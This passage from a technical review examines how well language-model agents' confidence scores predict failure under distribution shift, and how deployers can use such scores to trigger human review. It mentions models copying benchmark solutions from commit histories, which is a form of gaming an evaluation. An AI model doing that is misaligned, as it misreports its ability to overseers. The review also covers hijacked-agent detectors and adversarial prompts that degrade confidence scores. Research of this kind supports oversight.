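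A single temperature τ corrects for the average overconfidence in the calibration set, and that correction may be wrong for other inputs. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge, with one temperature fitted on similar questions and another on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The paper also tested its own method, CALM, which fine-tunes the model to answer correctly while adjusting a scale and an offset for each token in the training loss, so that predictions on held-out questions become less concentrated on one option. The table shows calibration error (ECE).

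| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Compared with no correction, the temperature from Alpaca worsened calibration for two models and improved it for the other two. A deployer without labels from the new distribution can't tell which will happen.

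CALM improved calibration for all four models despite the shift. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, a large loss to accept for better confidence scores, although the paper describes accuracy as preserved. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied more between training runs than those for the other two models. With free-form answers, where CALM was trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another, mean calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067. These results concern only calibration, so they don't show whether CALM helps a trigger separate failures from successes.

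Confidence can also shift when the inputs stay the same but the model changes. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned a Llama model on science questions and found that its calibration was best early in training. Further training raised accuracy only a little but made calibration much worse.

### Does trained confidence carry over to new subjects?

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately could help when inputs shift, if the model learns something general about when it fails. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to rate their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. They trained the first rating to match the share of several attempts at the same problem that succeed, because there is no answer to judge yet, and the second to match whether the model's answer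 is right.

Training used only maths problems with numerical answers. The researchers then tested the later rating on new maths problems, GPQA (expert-level science), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong). The table shows results before and after the confidence training.

| Questions | 7B, ECE | 7B, AUROC | 30B, ECE | 30B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
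| Maths | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Much of that gain survived the change of subject, since calibration improved on every dataset. But the remaining calibration error was usually several times larger than on maths. On SimpleQA, the 7B model was right 5% of the time and still had a calibration error of 0.30. The maths figures may be slightly too good, because the researchers used the same maths test to choose which version of each model to report.

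The gain in ranking was less reliable. On GPQA, the 30B model kept a useful gain, but the 7B model did not. The 7B model's Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always forecasting its 38% accuracy. A simpler method trains a single confidence rating, given after the answer, to match the success rate over several attempts. It had a higher AUROC than CALIBER for both models on both GPQA and TriviaQA. For a trigger, that may matter more than CALIBER's lower calibration error.

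Finlay and colleagues also swapped the training targets for the two ratings. On maths, this made little difference to the 7B model's calibration (an ECE of 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 without). On SimpleQA, the swap raised the ECE from 0.296 to 0.529. Tests on familiar questions would not have shown how much the choice of target mattered.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, found a similar problem when they compared ways to predict success from the question alone. Their method, CoCA, trains the model to state its confidence before it answers. It rewards the confidence tokens for matching the success rate over several attempts and the answer tokens for being correct. They compared CoCA with a probe on internal states and an assessor, a separate small model that reads the question and predicts success. They trained all three on maths. The table gives ECE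 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with AUROC in brackets.

| Score | Maths | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.52 (0.61) | 0.22 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.63) |
| Probe | 0.12 (0.84) | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.21 (0.64) |
| External assessor | 0.24 (0.83) | 0.29 (0.55) | 0.26 (0.61) |
| CoCA | 0.10 (0.71) | 0.16 (0.72) | 0.26 (0.69) |

On maths, the probe ranked answers best and was almost as well calibrated as CoCA. On code, its calibration error rose to 0.71. Overconfidence can't explain an error that large, because the model solved 77% of the problems. The probe must have given most of them very low confidence, averaging about 6%. A review trigger based on the probe would have sent almost every coding task to a person, including the three quarters that the model solved.

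CoCA's ranking held steady on the new subjects, but some of its calibration gains disappeared. With the 3-billion-parameter model, ECE on code was 0.28, compared with 0.30 for untrained stated confidence. The separate rewards seem important, because when Li and colleagues applied one combined reward to the whole response, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52 on code, though it hardly changed on maths. This may partly explain why a simplified version of CoCA without separate rewards did poorly in Finlay and colleagues' tests.

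### Calibration without labels

All of these methods require past answers labelled right or wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between answers instead. Its method, BASC, samples two answers to each of several hundred unlabelled questions and records whether they match. A single match gives little information about its question, but the matches across many questions show how agreement varies with the model's internal state.

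BASC trains a simple model on half of the questions to predict agreement from the internal state. On the other half, it fits a step function that converts those predictions into better-calibrated ones. After that, it needs only one answer per question. A version that uses less compute skips the training and applies the step function directly to token probabilities.

BASC was tested on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Without a shift, its average ECE on maths was 0.046, compared with 0.102 for raw token probabilities. When the calibration and test questions came from different maths datasets, the figures were 0.095 and 0.101, so BASC lost nearly all of its advantage. It kept more of its advantage on factual and science questions, where its ECE was 0.119 against 0.293 without a shift and 0.157 against 0.290 with one. Across language groups, such as Romance and non-Romance,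 BASC had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.135 for token probabilities.

Without a shift, the lower-compute version had the lowest average error of the single-answer methods that use no labels. When the maths dataset changed, its ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.140, which was worse than that of the unadjusted token probabilities. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement varies between datasets.

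BASC needs no labels, so the shop could refit it on tickets from a new country within days by having the agent answer each ticket twice. But the refit would calibrate the scores to agreement between the two answers, so BASC would assign high confidence to any mistake that the agent repeats.

### When the wording changes

Harmless changes in wording should not trigger human review. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how much such changes affect the scores from 10 confidence methods on 11 models. They reworded the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", but kept the question fixed. Scores for answers with the same meaning barely changed. On the two datasets the paper reports in most detail, the standard deviation of these scores was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method.

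The scores also changed little when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the scores differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. For stated confidence, the gap was only 0.03 on one dataset and 0.07 on the other. P(True) did better, at 0.18 and 0.25. A classifier that reads only the question had a gap of zero, because it gives every answer to a question the same score. The stated-confidence results suggest that the shop's agent might report nearly the same confidence whether it refuses or grants a refund.

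In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a confidence score that used each question's difficulty but ignored the answer, and it still had a good AUROC of 0.83. Such a score could help send hard tasks to a person, but it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones on the same task. Its value under shift would also depend on whether the question still showed how hard the task was. For example, a refund request affected by a new law it doesn't mention looks as easy as any other.

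Changing only the instructions is a mild test. Bakman and colleagues also put one or two typing errors in each question, or added three earlier questions and answers to the conversation. Most scores ranked answers about as well as before. The scores did worse when the prompt told the model to be confident and avoid hesitation, especially token-probability scores on GPT-4o-mini. Scores based on agreement between samples were less affected. The researchers had searched for a prompt that would damage the scores on that model, so ordinary prompts may do less harm. But a deployer could easily tell an agent to "be confident" to make it sound professional.

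### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction is meant to keep errors at a chosen rate without assuming that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Karimi and colleagues used it to set the threshold for their version of semantic entropy. An agent can also apply it to its options to decide whether to ask for help.

Suppose the shop has 99 past cases in which it knows the right action. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability the agent gave that action, so a high score means the agent gave the right action a low probability. To keep the right action 90% of the time, the shop uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, then in a new case the agent should keep every action with a probability of at least 0.2.

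KnowNo, a system presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), uses this method for robots controlled by a language model. The model writes several possible next actions as lettered options, and the probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score. If exactly one option meets the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should keep both options and ask which bowl to use.

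The shop's agent would handle "cancel my order" in the same way. If it gave the headphones a probability of 0.6 and the keyboard 0.4, it would keep both options and ask the customer which order to cancel. But if it gave 0.97 to refusing the 40-day return and 0.03 to granting it, it would keep only the refusal and send it without asking anyone.

The guarantee holds if the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the score is no higher than the threshold and the right action stays in the set.

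When the inputs shift, every position is no longer equally likely. After the new law, the right action in the headphone case is to grant the refund, which has a probability of 0.03 and so a score of 0.97. Scores that high will nearly always rank near the top of the list. The threshold is still the correct 90th value for the old cases, but it gives no guarantee for the new ones.

Exchangeability wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the 90% is an average over all cases. In the shop example from the first section, 100 of 1,000 tasks are unfamiliar. If the calibration cases contain the same mix, the method could miss the right action in all 100 and still meet the 90% guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the agent asks for help. If the model spreads its probabilities evenly, the agent will keep many options and ask for help most of the time.

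### What a correction for shift requires

One correction weights each past case by how common that kind of input is now, divided by how common it was before. If questions about tax rose from 10% of requests to 50%, each old tax case counts 5 times and each other case about 0.56 times. The shop then picks its threshold from the weighted scores. It can estimate the weights from unlabelled requests, but the method assumes that the right action for a given input hasn't changed.

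The headphone case breaks that assumption. If customers don't mention the new law, their messages look like the old ones, so the weights are all close to 1 and the correction does nothing. If a customer quotes the statute and no past customer did, there are no old cases to weight, so the method keeps every option and the case goes to a person. That result is sensible, but the method is then acting as an OOD detector, and it works only if the shop can recognise the message as new.

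Another correction adjusts the threshold as results come in. After each case, the agent keeps more options if the right action was missing from its set and slightly fewer if it was present. Over a long period, the error rate approaches the target even if the inputs keep changing. But the shop must find out the right action even for cases that nobody reviewed, and it may learn of a wrongly refused refund only when a customer complains. Early mistakes also reach customers before the threshold has moved.

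A third option is to leave a safety margin. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.1 between the old cases and the new ones, a threshold that kept the right action 90% of the time will still keep it at least 80% of the time. This requires knowing that limit, which must cover changes in the right actions as well as in the requests. Unlabelled requests can't show how often the right action has changed.

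### What these tests leave unknown about agents

Apart from CoCA's coding problems, nearly all the shift tests above used questions with short answers that software or another model could check. The tests changed the subject, language or wording, but none changed what a tool does or what a company's policy allows. Lv and colleagues did change a tool's rule without changing its name, as described in the first section, but they measured how often agents succeeded, not how the change affected a confidence threshold.

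Agents also write longer texts with several claims. One message from the support agent might give an order date, a policy and an amount of money, any of which could be wrong. When Bakman and colleagues applied their scores to individual claims in biographies and other long answers, the scores separated true claims from false ones less well than they separated right from wrong answers to trivia.

Tool results could make shifts easier to notice if they lower the agent's confidence, or harder to notice if they raise it. The question-answering results can't show which effect is stronger, because in most of those tests the model answered from memory.

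Setting a threshold is also harder for runs than for questions. At the shop's failure rate of 15%, 500 labelled runs contain about 75 failures. If a threshold catches 60 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, plus or minus about 9 percentage points, even before the inputs shift. The effect of a shift could be tested directly by setting thresholds on one part of a customer-service benchmark, such as the retail tasks in τ²-bench, then measuring recall and the number of runs sent to review on the telecom tasks.

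## Can a warning come in time during a long task?

The support agent may take ten steps to handle a return, but only a few, such as paying out money or sending a refusal, affect the customer. A useful warning has to come before those steps, so a deployer needs a score that predicts, partway through the run, whether the whole run will succeed. Agents can easily state their confidence in each step, but combining those confidences does not give an accurate forecast for the run, even when each one is accurate.

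### Why step confidences don't multiply

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has to get two steps right. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent states 50% confidence in each, so its step confidences are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But suppose a single coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the agent completes the task half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it never does. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no one can tell from them which case the agent is in.

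For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact formula is:

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the second term is +0.25 or −0.25. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.855, while multiplying their success rates gives 0.81. Correlations between an agent's steps are probably positive more often than negative, because an early mistake, such as a misread date, makes later steps fail too. When the correlation is positive, multiplying success rates underestimates the agent's reliability.

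To calculate how often an agent completes a task, researchers should multiply the chances that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. If that chance is 98% at every step, the agent completes 67% of 20-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. The chance is hard to estimate for late steps because few runs reach them without a mistake. The formula also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which is wrong for an agent that retries a failed lookup. Researchers could instead count a step as successful if the task is still achievable afterwards, but nobody can observe that while the agent is working.

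Overconfidence at each step can distort confidence in the whole task more than correlation between errors does. An agent that states 95% confidence but succeeds 85% of the time is off by 10 points on one step. Over four independent steps, the product of its stated confidences is 81%, but its real success rate is 52%. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. They could measure a correlation between errors in only one of four conditions. In that condition, compounded overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the error and correlation contributed 0.048. A simple model fitted to the same step confidences removed most of the error.

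### Asking about the whole task at every step

A deployer can avoid multiplying by asking the agent at every step how likely it is to succeed in the end. To score these forecasts, Lin and colleagues introduced the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the final outcome of that run, then computes the standard ECE over all the pairs.

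The test used 300 questions from HotpotQA and an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could search for a page or give its answer. Treating each step as a checkpoint gave 954 forecasts with a TC-ECE of 0.125.

That average combines underconfidence at the start of runs with overconfidence later. At step 1, the average forecast was 16.6 percentage points below the success rate. At step 6, it was 32.0 points above the success rate of the runs still going. The agent succeeded in 65.7% of all runs but in only 13.3% of the 15 runs that lasted six steps, so its average forecast must have been about 49% at step 1 and 45% at step 6. The agent was almost as confident in the long runs, although most of them were about to fail.

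Recalibrating with a single curve fitted to all the checkpoints lowered TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. A deployer who looked only at the overall figure would think the forecasts were nearly perfect, even though they were still far too high for the runs that most needed a warning.

Lin and colleagues also built a baseline that uses only the step number. Its TC-ECE was 0.046, much better than that of the agent's raw forecasts. Its AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones was 0.562, compared with 0.591 for the forecasts and 0.630 for the running product of step confidences. After correction for the number of comparisons, the forecasts did not differ significantly from the baseline on any measure. The product's advantage in AUROC remained significant, despite the problems with multiplying confidences.

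Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is narrow. The model dates from 2024, and 201 of the 300 runs took exactly three steps, so the step number could vary little. They present the results as a demonstration of the measure and warn against drawing general conclusions from them about stated confidence.

They gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026 to check whether a stronger model would behave differently. It answered more questions correctly (71.7%) but had twice the calibration error, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early in the run and 0.608 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Its forecasts still ranked runs significantly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because nearly all the runs were short. So the forecasts were more useful for choosing which runs to review than their calibration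 would suggest.

### Tasks of up to fifty steps

A three-step search leaves little time for a warning, so Lin and colleagues repeated the test on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the agent has up to 50 steps to find and move objects. They tested two small open models on 134 games, most of them several times. Each gap in the table is the average forecast minus the success rate.

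| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| Gap, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Gap, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| AUROC, forecast of success | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC, product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| AUROC, step number only | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Both models were badly overconfident late in the run, as they were on HotpotQA. Llama's gaps imply that its average forecast rose from about 62% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten. Failing runs contribute most of the late steps, so this rise alone could have pushed Llama's AUROC below 0.5. A trigger with a fixed threshold would have flagged many runs near the start and progressively fewer as they went wrong.

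The step number predicts failure well because a run ends as soon as the agent completes the chore, while a failing agent continues until the step limit. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore, which it completed 97% of the time, and 46 steps on the hardest, which it completed 13.5% of the time.

But this AUROC compares steps from anywhere in a run, so the baseline gets credit for ranking step 5 of a success above step 45 of a failure. At step 10, every run has the same step number, so the baseline can't distinguish the runs that are likely to fail. Using it to trigger review would amount to setting a time limit. A forecast could have a lower overall AUROC than the baseline and still be more useful at step 10, so comparisons at the same step matter more for an early warning.

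The agents also stated their confidence in each action. These estimates were too low on average at every stage, even late in the run, when the forecasts of overall success were much too high. A deployer who has checked one of these measures therefore can't assume that the other is off in the same direction.

ALFWorld's planner can compute how many steps remain to the goal, so the researchers could find the first action that took the agent further from the goal. In runs with such an error, the first error came 35% of the way through on average for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agents' average confidence in that action was about 85%, so a threshold on step confidence would usually have missed it.

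In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet it completed the chore in only 10% of them with Qwen and 8% with Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used up in undoing the damage. Hard games may also cause both the error and the failure, in which case catching the error would save fewer runs than these figures suggest.

The ALFWorld results come from one simulated environment and two small models, and what counts as an error depends on how the planner measures progress. The researchers also lost 3 of Llama's 16 batches of runs because the planner took too long, which may have removed some awkward situations from the data.

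### Training the agent on the final outcome

The agents in these tests had no special training in forecasting their own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tests such training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward for each step's stated confidence c is based on the Brier score and uses the final outcome Y of the run:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the agent states 80% confidence at step 3 and the run eventually fails, that step scores only 0.36, even if nothing had gone wrong by then.

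In the first experiment, the model was trained on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives AUROC for predicting success from a single step. In the entropy rows, low token entropy counts as a sign of success.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
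| Stated confidence, after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Token entropy, before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy, after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Step number and output length, after training | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Token entropy was the better signal in all three environments before training, but stated confidence was better afterward. Training reduced average entropy about sixfold, and on TextWorld and WebShop, entropy then tended to be lower on steps from failing runs than on steps from successful ones. A deployer who kept using high token entropy to trigger review after this training would therefore have tended to review successful runs instead of failing ones in those two environments.

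Stated confidence improved partly because the model learned to state a number at all. The study counted a missing number as 50%, and on WebShop the untrained model gave a readable number only 8% of the time. On steps where it did give a number, the untrained model had an AUROC of about 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld, so the true improvement on those two is smaller than the one in the table.

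A baseline that used only step number and output length beat the trained confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld. Training still improved the confidence scores. After the study statistically controlled for step number and length, trained confidence had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained model's were close to 0.5. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they are based on about 20 successful steps.

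In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks, with four variants of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the drop came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Successful runs are short, so they supplied only 5.7% of all steps, and an agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had an even lower ECE.

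Better evidence comes from the first three steps of each run, where the step number does not help predict success. Training raised AUROC on these steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards. A control that rewarded only the correct format had almost no effect, and the training did not make the agent noticeably worse at its tasks.

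Because the agent attempted each task several times, the study could also separate two abilities: distinguishing tasks the agent usually completes from those it usually fails, and distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task.

The improvement was mostly between tasks, where early AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Within tasks, early AUROC was 0.606 before and 0.585 to 0.661 after, with no detectable gain. The agent was also better at telling tasks apart at its first step, before the environment had responded to any of its actions.

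The within-task comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed, so they could have missed a modest gain. On TextWorld, within-task AUROC did improve by 0.07 over the first three steps. The study could not determine whether the confidence reward caused this or the agent had merely begun to state a number more often.

A support agent with this training might learn to pass disputes involving several orders to a person as soon as they arrive. It would be less likely to detect that an ordinary refund was going wrong because it had misread the date. The test tasks also came from the same environments as the training tasks, so the results don't show whether the agent could identify a new kind of task that it was likely to fail.

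### Combining signals from the whole run

Another approach combines the signals from all of an agent's steps without changing the agent. Oh and colleagues tried simple averages on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the first section. For GPT-4.1, averaged stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.685 on telecom tasks but only 0.575 on retail tasks. For Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks, the AUROC was 0.523 for averaged stated confidence and about 0.47 for the two token-probability measures. Kimi's telecom results (0.58 to 0.66) are weak evidence because it succeeded in 96.5% of those runs, leaving few failures to detect.

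They also plotted the agents' average uncertainty over the run. The curves did not clearly separate successful runs from failed ones, and on telecom tasks uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than of successful ones. A trigger based on rising uncertainty would have missed those failures.

An average also includes uncertainty that the agent has already resolved. If a customer writes "cancel my order" and the agent asks which one, its uncertainty before the question stays in the average even after the customer answers. The average can make that run look riskier than one in which the agent confidently follows an outdated policy, so Oh and colleagues call for methods that account for what an agent learns by asking questions and using tools. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to group an agent's actions by type and expects to find patterns in confidence that give early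 warning of failure.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which the second section compared with internal-state probes, keeps more detail than an average. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) designed its 48 features to cover a complete run, including variation within each step, the first and last steps, and the run's length. A logistic regression trained on past runs uses these features to estimate the chance of success. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the method's AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.655 for stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

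Zhang and colleagues then applied the trained model to benchmarks it had not seen. The table compares its results with those of a model trained on the target benchmark. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GAIA contains open-ended tasks that require planning and tools.

| Training → test | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target |
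|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| Seven benchmarks → GAIA | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.118 | 0.142 |

The method transferred well between two sets of factual questions but poorly from factual questions to expert science. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred model ranked runs as well as the model trained on that benchmark, but its probabilities were off by 50 points on average. A threshold chosen on MMLU-Pro would therefore be far off on Humanity's Last Exam.

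Of these results, the one on GAIA comes closest to testing an agent on unfamiliar work. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on the seven other benchmarks had the lowest ECE there. Its AUROC matters more for triggering review, and at 0.647 it was only slightly better than the 0.607 from the last step's token probabilities alone. The correctness labels came from another language model, which agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so label errors may have lowered all the scores a little.

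### What a monitor can know before the run ends

Some of the best predictors of failure aren't available until the agent has finished. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the most important feature on a benchmark usually described either the first or the last step, and on GPQA the last step mattered most. They suggest applying similar features to unfinished runs. A monitor that triggers review during a task wouldn't have the real last step, so it would probably be less accurate than the results for complete runs suggest.

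The total length of a run is even more misleading, because it can almost reveal the outcome but isn't available until the run ends. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the agent succeeded in 77% of the runs that took three steps and 13% of those that took six. Adding the final length to the step-number baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. For Llama on ALFWorld, it raised the AUROC from 0.768 to about 0.99, which is close to perfect separation. A monitor at step 8 can use the number of steps so far, the step limit and everything in the history, but not the number of steps remaining.

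For the same reason, a monitor can't apply a rule such as "flag the run if confidence is low at the halfway point". Oh and colleagues plot uncertainty against the share of the run completed, which is useful for studying finished runs, but nobody knows that share during a live run. A rule that checks confidence at a fixed step, such as step 10, avoids this problem.

A deployer could correct for late overconfidence by setting a separate threshold for each stage of the run, but this needs enough long runs with known outcomes, and the HotpotQA test had only 15 runs at step 6. An overall correction needs fewer runs. Lin and colleagues found that recalibrating with 25 labelled runs improved the agent's forecasts in about three quarters of their trials. More labelled runs improved calibration further but not AUROC.

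Checking at every step also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good runs and the checks are independent, 64% of good 20-step runs will trigger at least one alarm. Real checks share most of their history, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold tested on single steps will still flag more runs than its single-step rate suggests.

Testing a live trigger is also complicated because nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded in a run the trigger stopped, and only the runs it lets through reach later steps. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off such interventions during evaluation or correcting for their effect. The shop could record alarms in a simulated environment without acting on them.

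Those records should include the time of each alarm relative to the first action the agent can't undo. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. The runs may be equally likely to fail, but only the first mistake is easy to fix. Suppose a trigger flags 80 of the shop's 100 failing runs, but 50 of those alarms come after the agent has paid out money or sent its refusal. Its recall is 80% over whole runs, but 30% if only alarms raised before those actions count.

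The simplest remedy is to run the check just before each such action. A warning at that point can still prevent the harm, and the monitor can use every lookup the agent has made so far.

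## Why is it hard to build a labelled test set of unfamiliar tasks?

To measure how many failures a trigger catches on unfamiliar tasks, the shop needs a set of runs labelled by whether the task was unfamiliar and whether the run failed. Both labels are easy to get wrong, and most agent studies record only outcomes, probably because benchmark tasks come with a grader but no record of what the model has already seen.

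### Has the model seen the task before?

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can only look for signs that it included a particular task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a search on a widely used set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its human-written fix, then had it prompt three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix to some login code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced a task's description and fix from its ID alone.

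Reciting a fix shows that a model has seen it, but models may also have trained on fixes they can't recite. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Kaddour and colleagues used to test stated confidence, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. The models have probably memorised fewer of these tasks, but the tasks may still be familiar.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in calling a benchmark contaminated, because leaked tasks can make rivals look better. But OpenAI printed several of the recited passages beside the original fixes, so readers can check those examples.

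Answers can also leak while the agent is working. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A model could solve a task like this by copying the answer, even if the task was new to it.

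Researchers also disagree about how different a task has to be before it counts as new. In their survey of agent generalizability, Zhang and colleagues compare three claims that an agent generalises. The first is based on moving objects around various indoor rooms, the second on similar work indoors and outdoors, and the third on web tasks in travel, information services and shopping. They propose placing each claim in a shared hierarchy, such as "web → travel → ticket booking", perhaps based on an official classification of industries. That would make claims easier to compare, but the hierarchy covers only subject matter, so the headphone return would belong under "retail → returns" both before and after the new law.

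### Four ways to construct unfamiliar tasks

Test designers mostly build unfamiliar tasks in one of four ways. The table gives an example of each for the shop's agent and a reason the example might actually be familiar.

| Construction | Example | Why it may be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the model | A refund for a phone released last month | The usual policy applies |
| Held-out subjects or tools | A hotel cancellation, for an agent tuned on refunds | The underlying model has probably read many hotel policies |
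| Altered environments | The order database refuses access | Public documentation covers such errors |
| Impossible or underspecified tasks | "Cancel my order", from a customer with two orders | The shop gets this message every week |

A task written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, but it may still resemble tasks that were. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built a generator that can write new tasks whenever the old ones may have leaked. The generator starts from the instructions in eight existing benchmarks, so a model may have seen many similar tasks.

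*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates tasks that need a broader range of tool sequences. Models that had scored close to the maximum on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, did worse on the generated tasks. However, the method is also designed to make tasks difficult, so the drop doesn't show that novelty caused the failures.

Holding out whole subjects or tools makes a bigger change. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) puts agents in themed escape rooms, where they must work out from clues how to use unfamiliar tools and pass the output of one tool to the next. An agent can't rely on knowing how shops or airlines usually work. But if it fails, the cause may be the long chain of steps rather than the unfamiliar tools. Holding out tasks while keeping the same tools may be too mild a test, since *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that detectors did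 about as well on unseen tasks but lost the advantage they had on familiar tools once about half the tools were new.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) changes facts instead of tools. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs to get a value from a tool, and that value differs from the one it has probably memorised. The other 250 need no tool. A rule-based classifier and two language models vote on what went wrong in each run. These tasks test whether an agent relies on its tools over its memory. An agent that always relied on its tools could do well on them and still refuse the headphone refund, because the outdated information there comes from a tool.

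The most detailed example of altered environments is ImpasseBench, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built for *Knowing When to Stop* from 102 solvable coding tasks in ten Python projects. They added 12 kinds of fault, one at a time. Six, such as a read-only file system, block the repair until somebody outside helps. Three prevent only testing, two disappear if the agent tries again, and in the last, the reported bug is already absent. An agent therefore does badly on the temporary faults if it gives up at the first error, and on the permanent ones if it never gives up.

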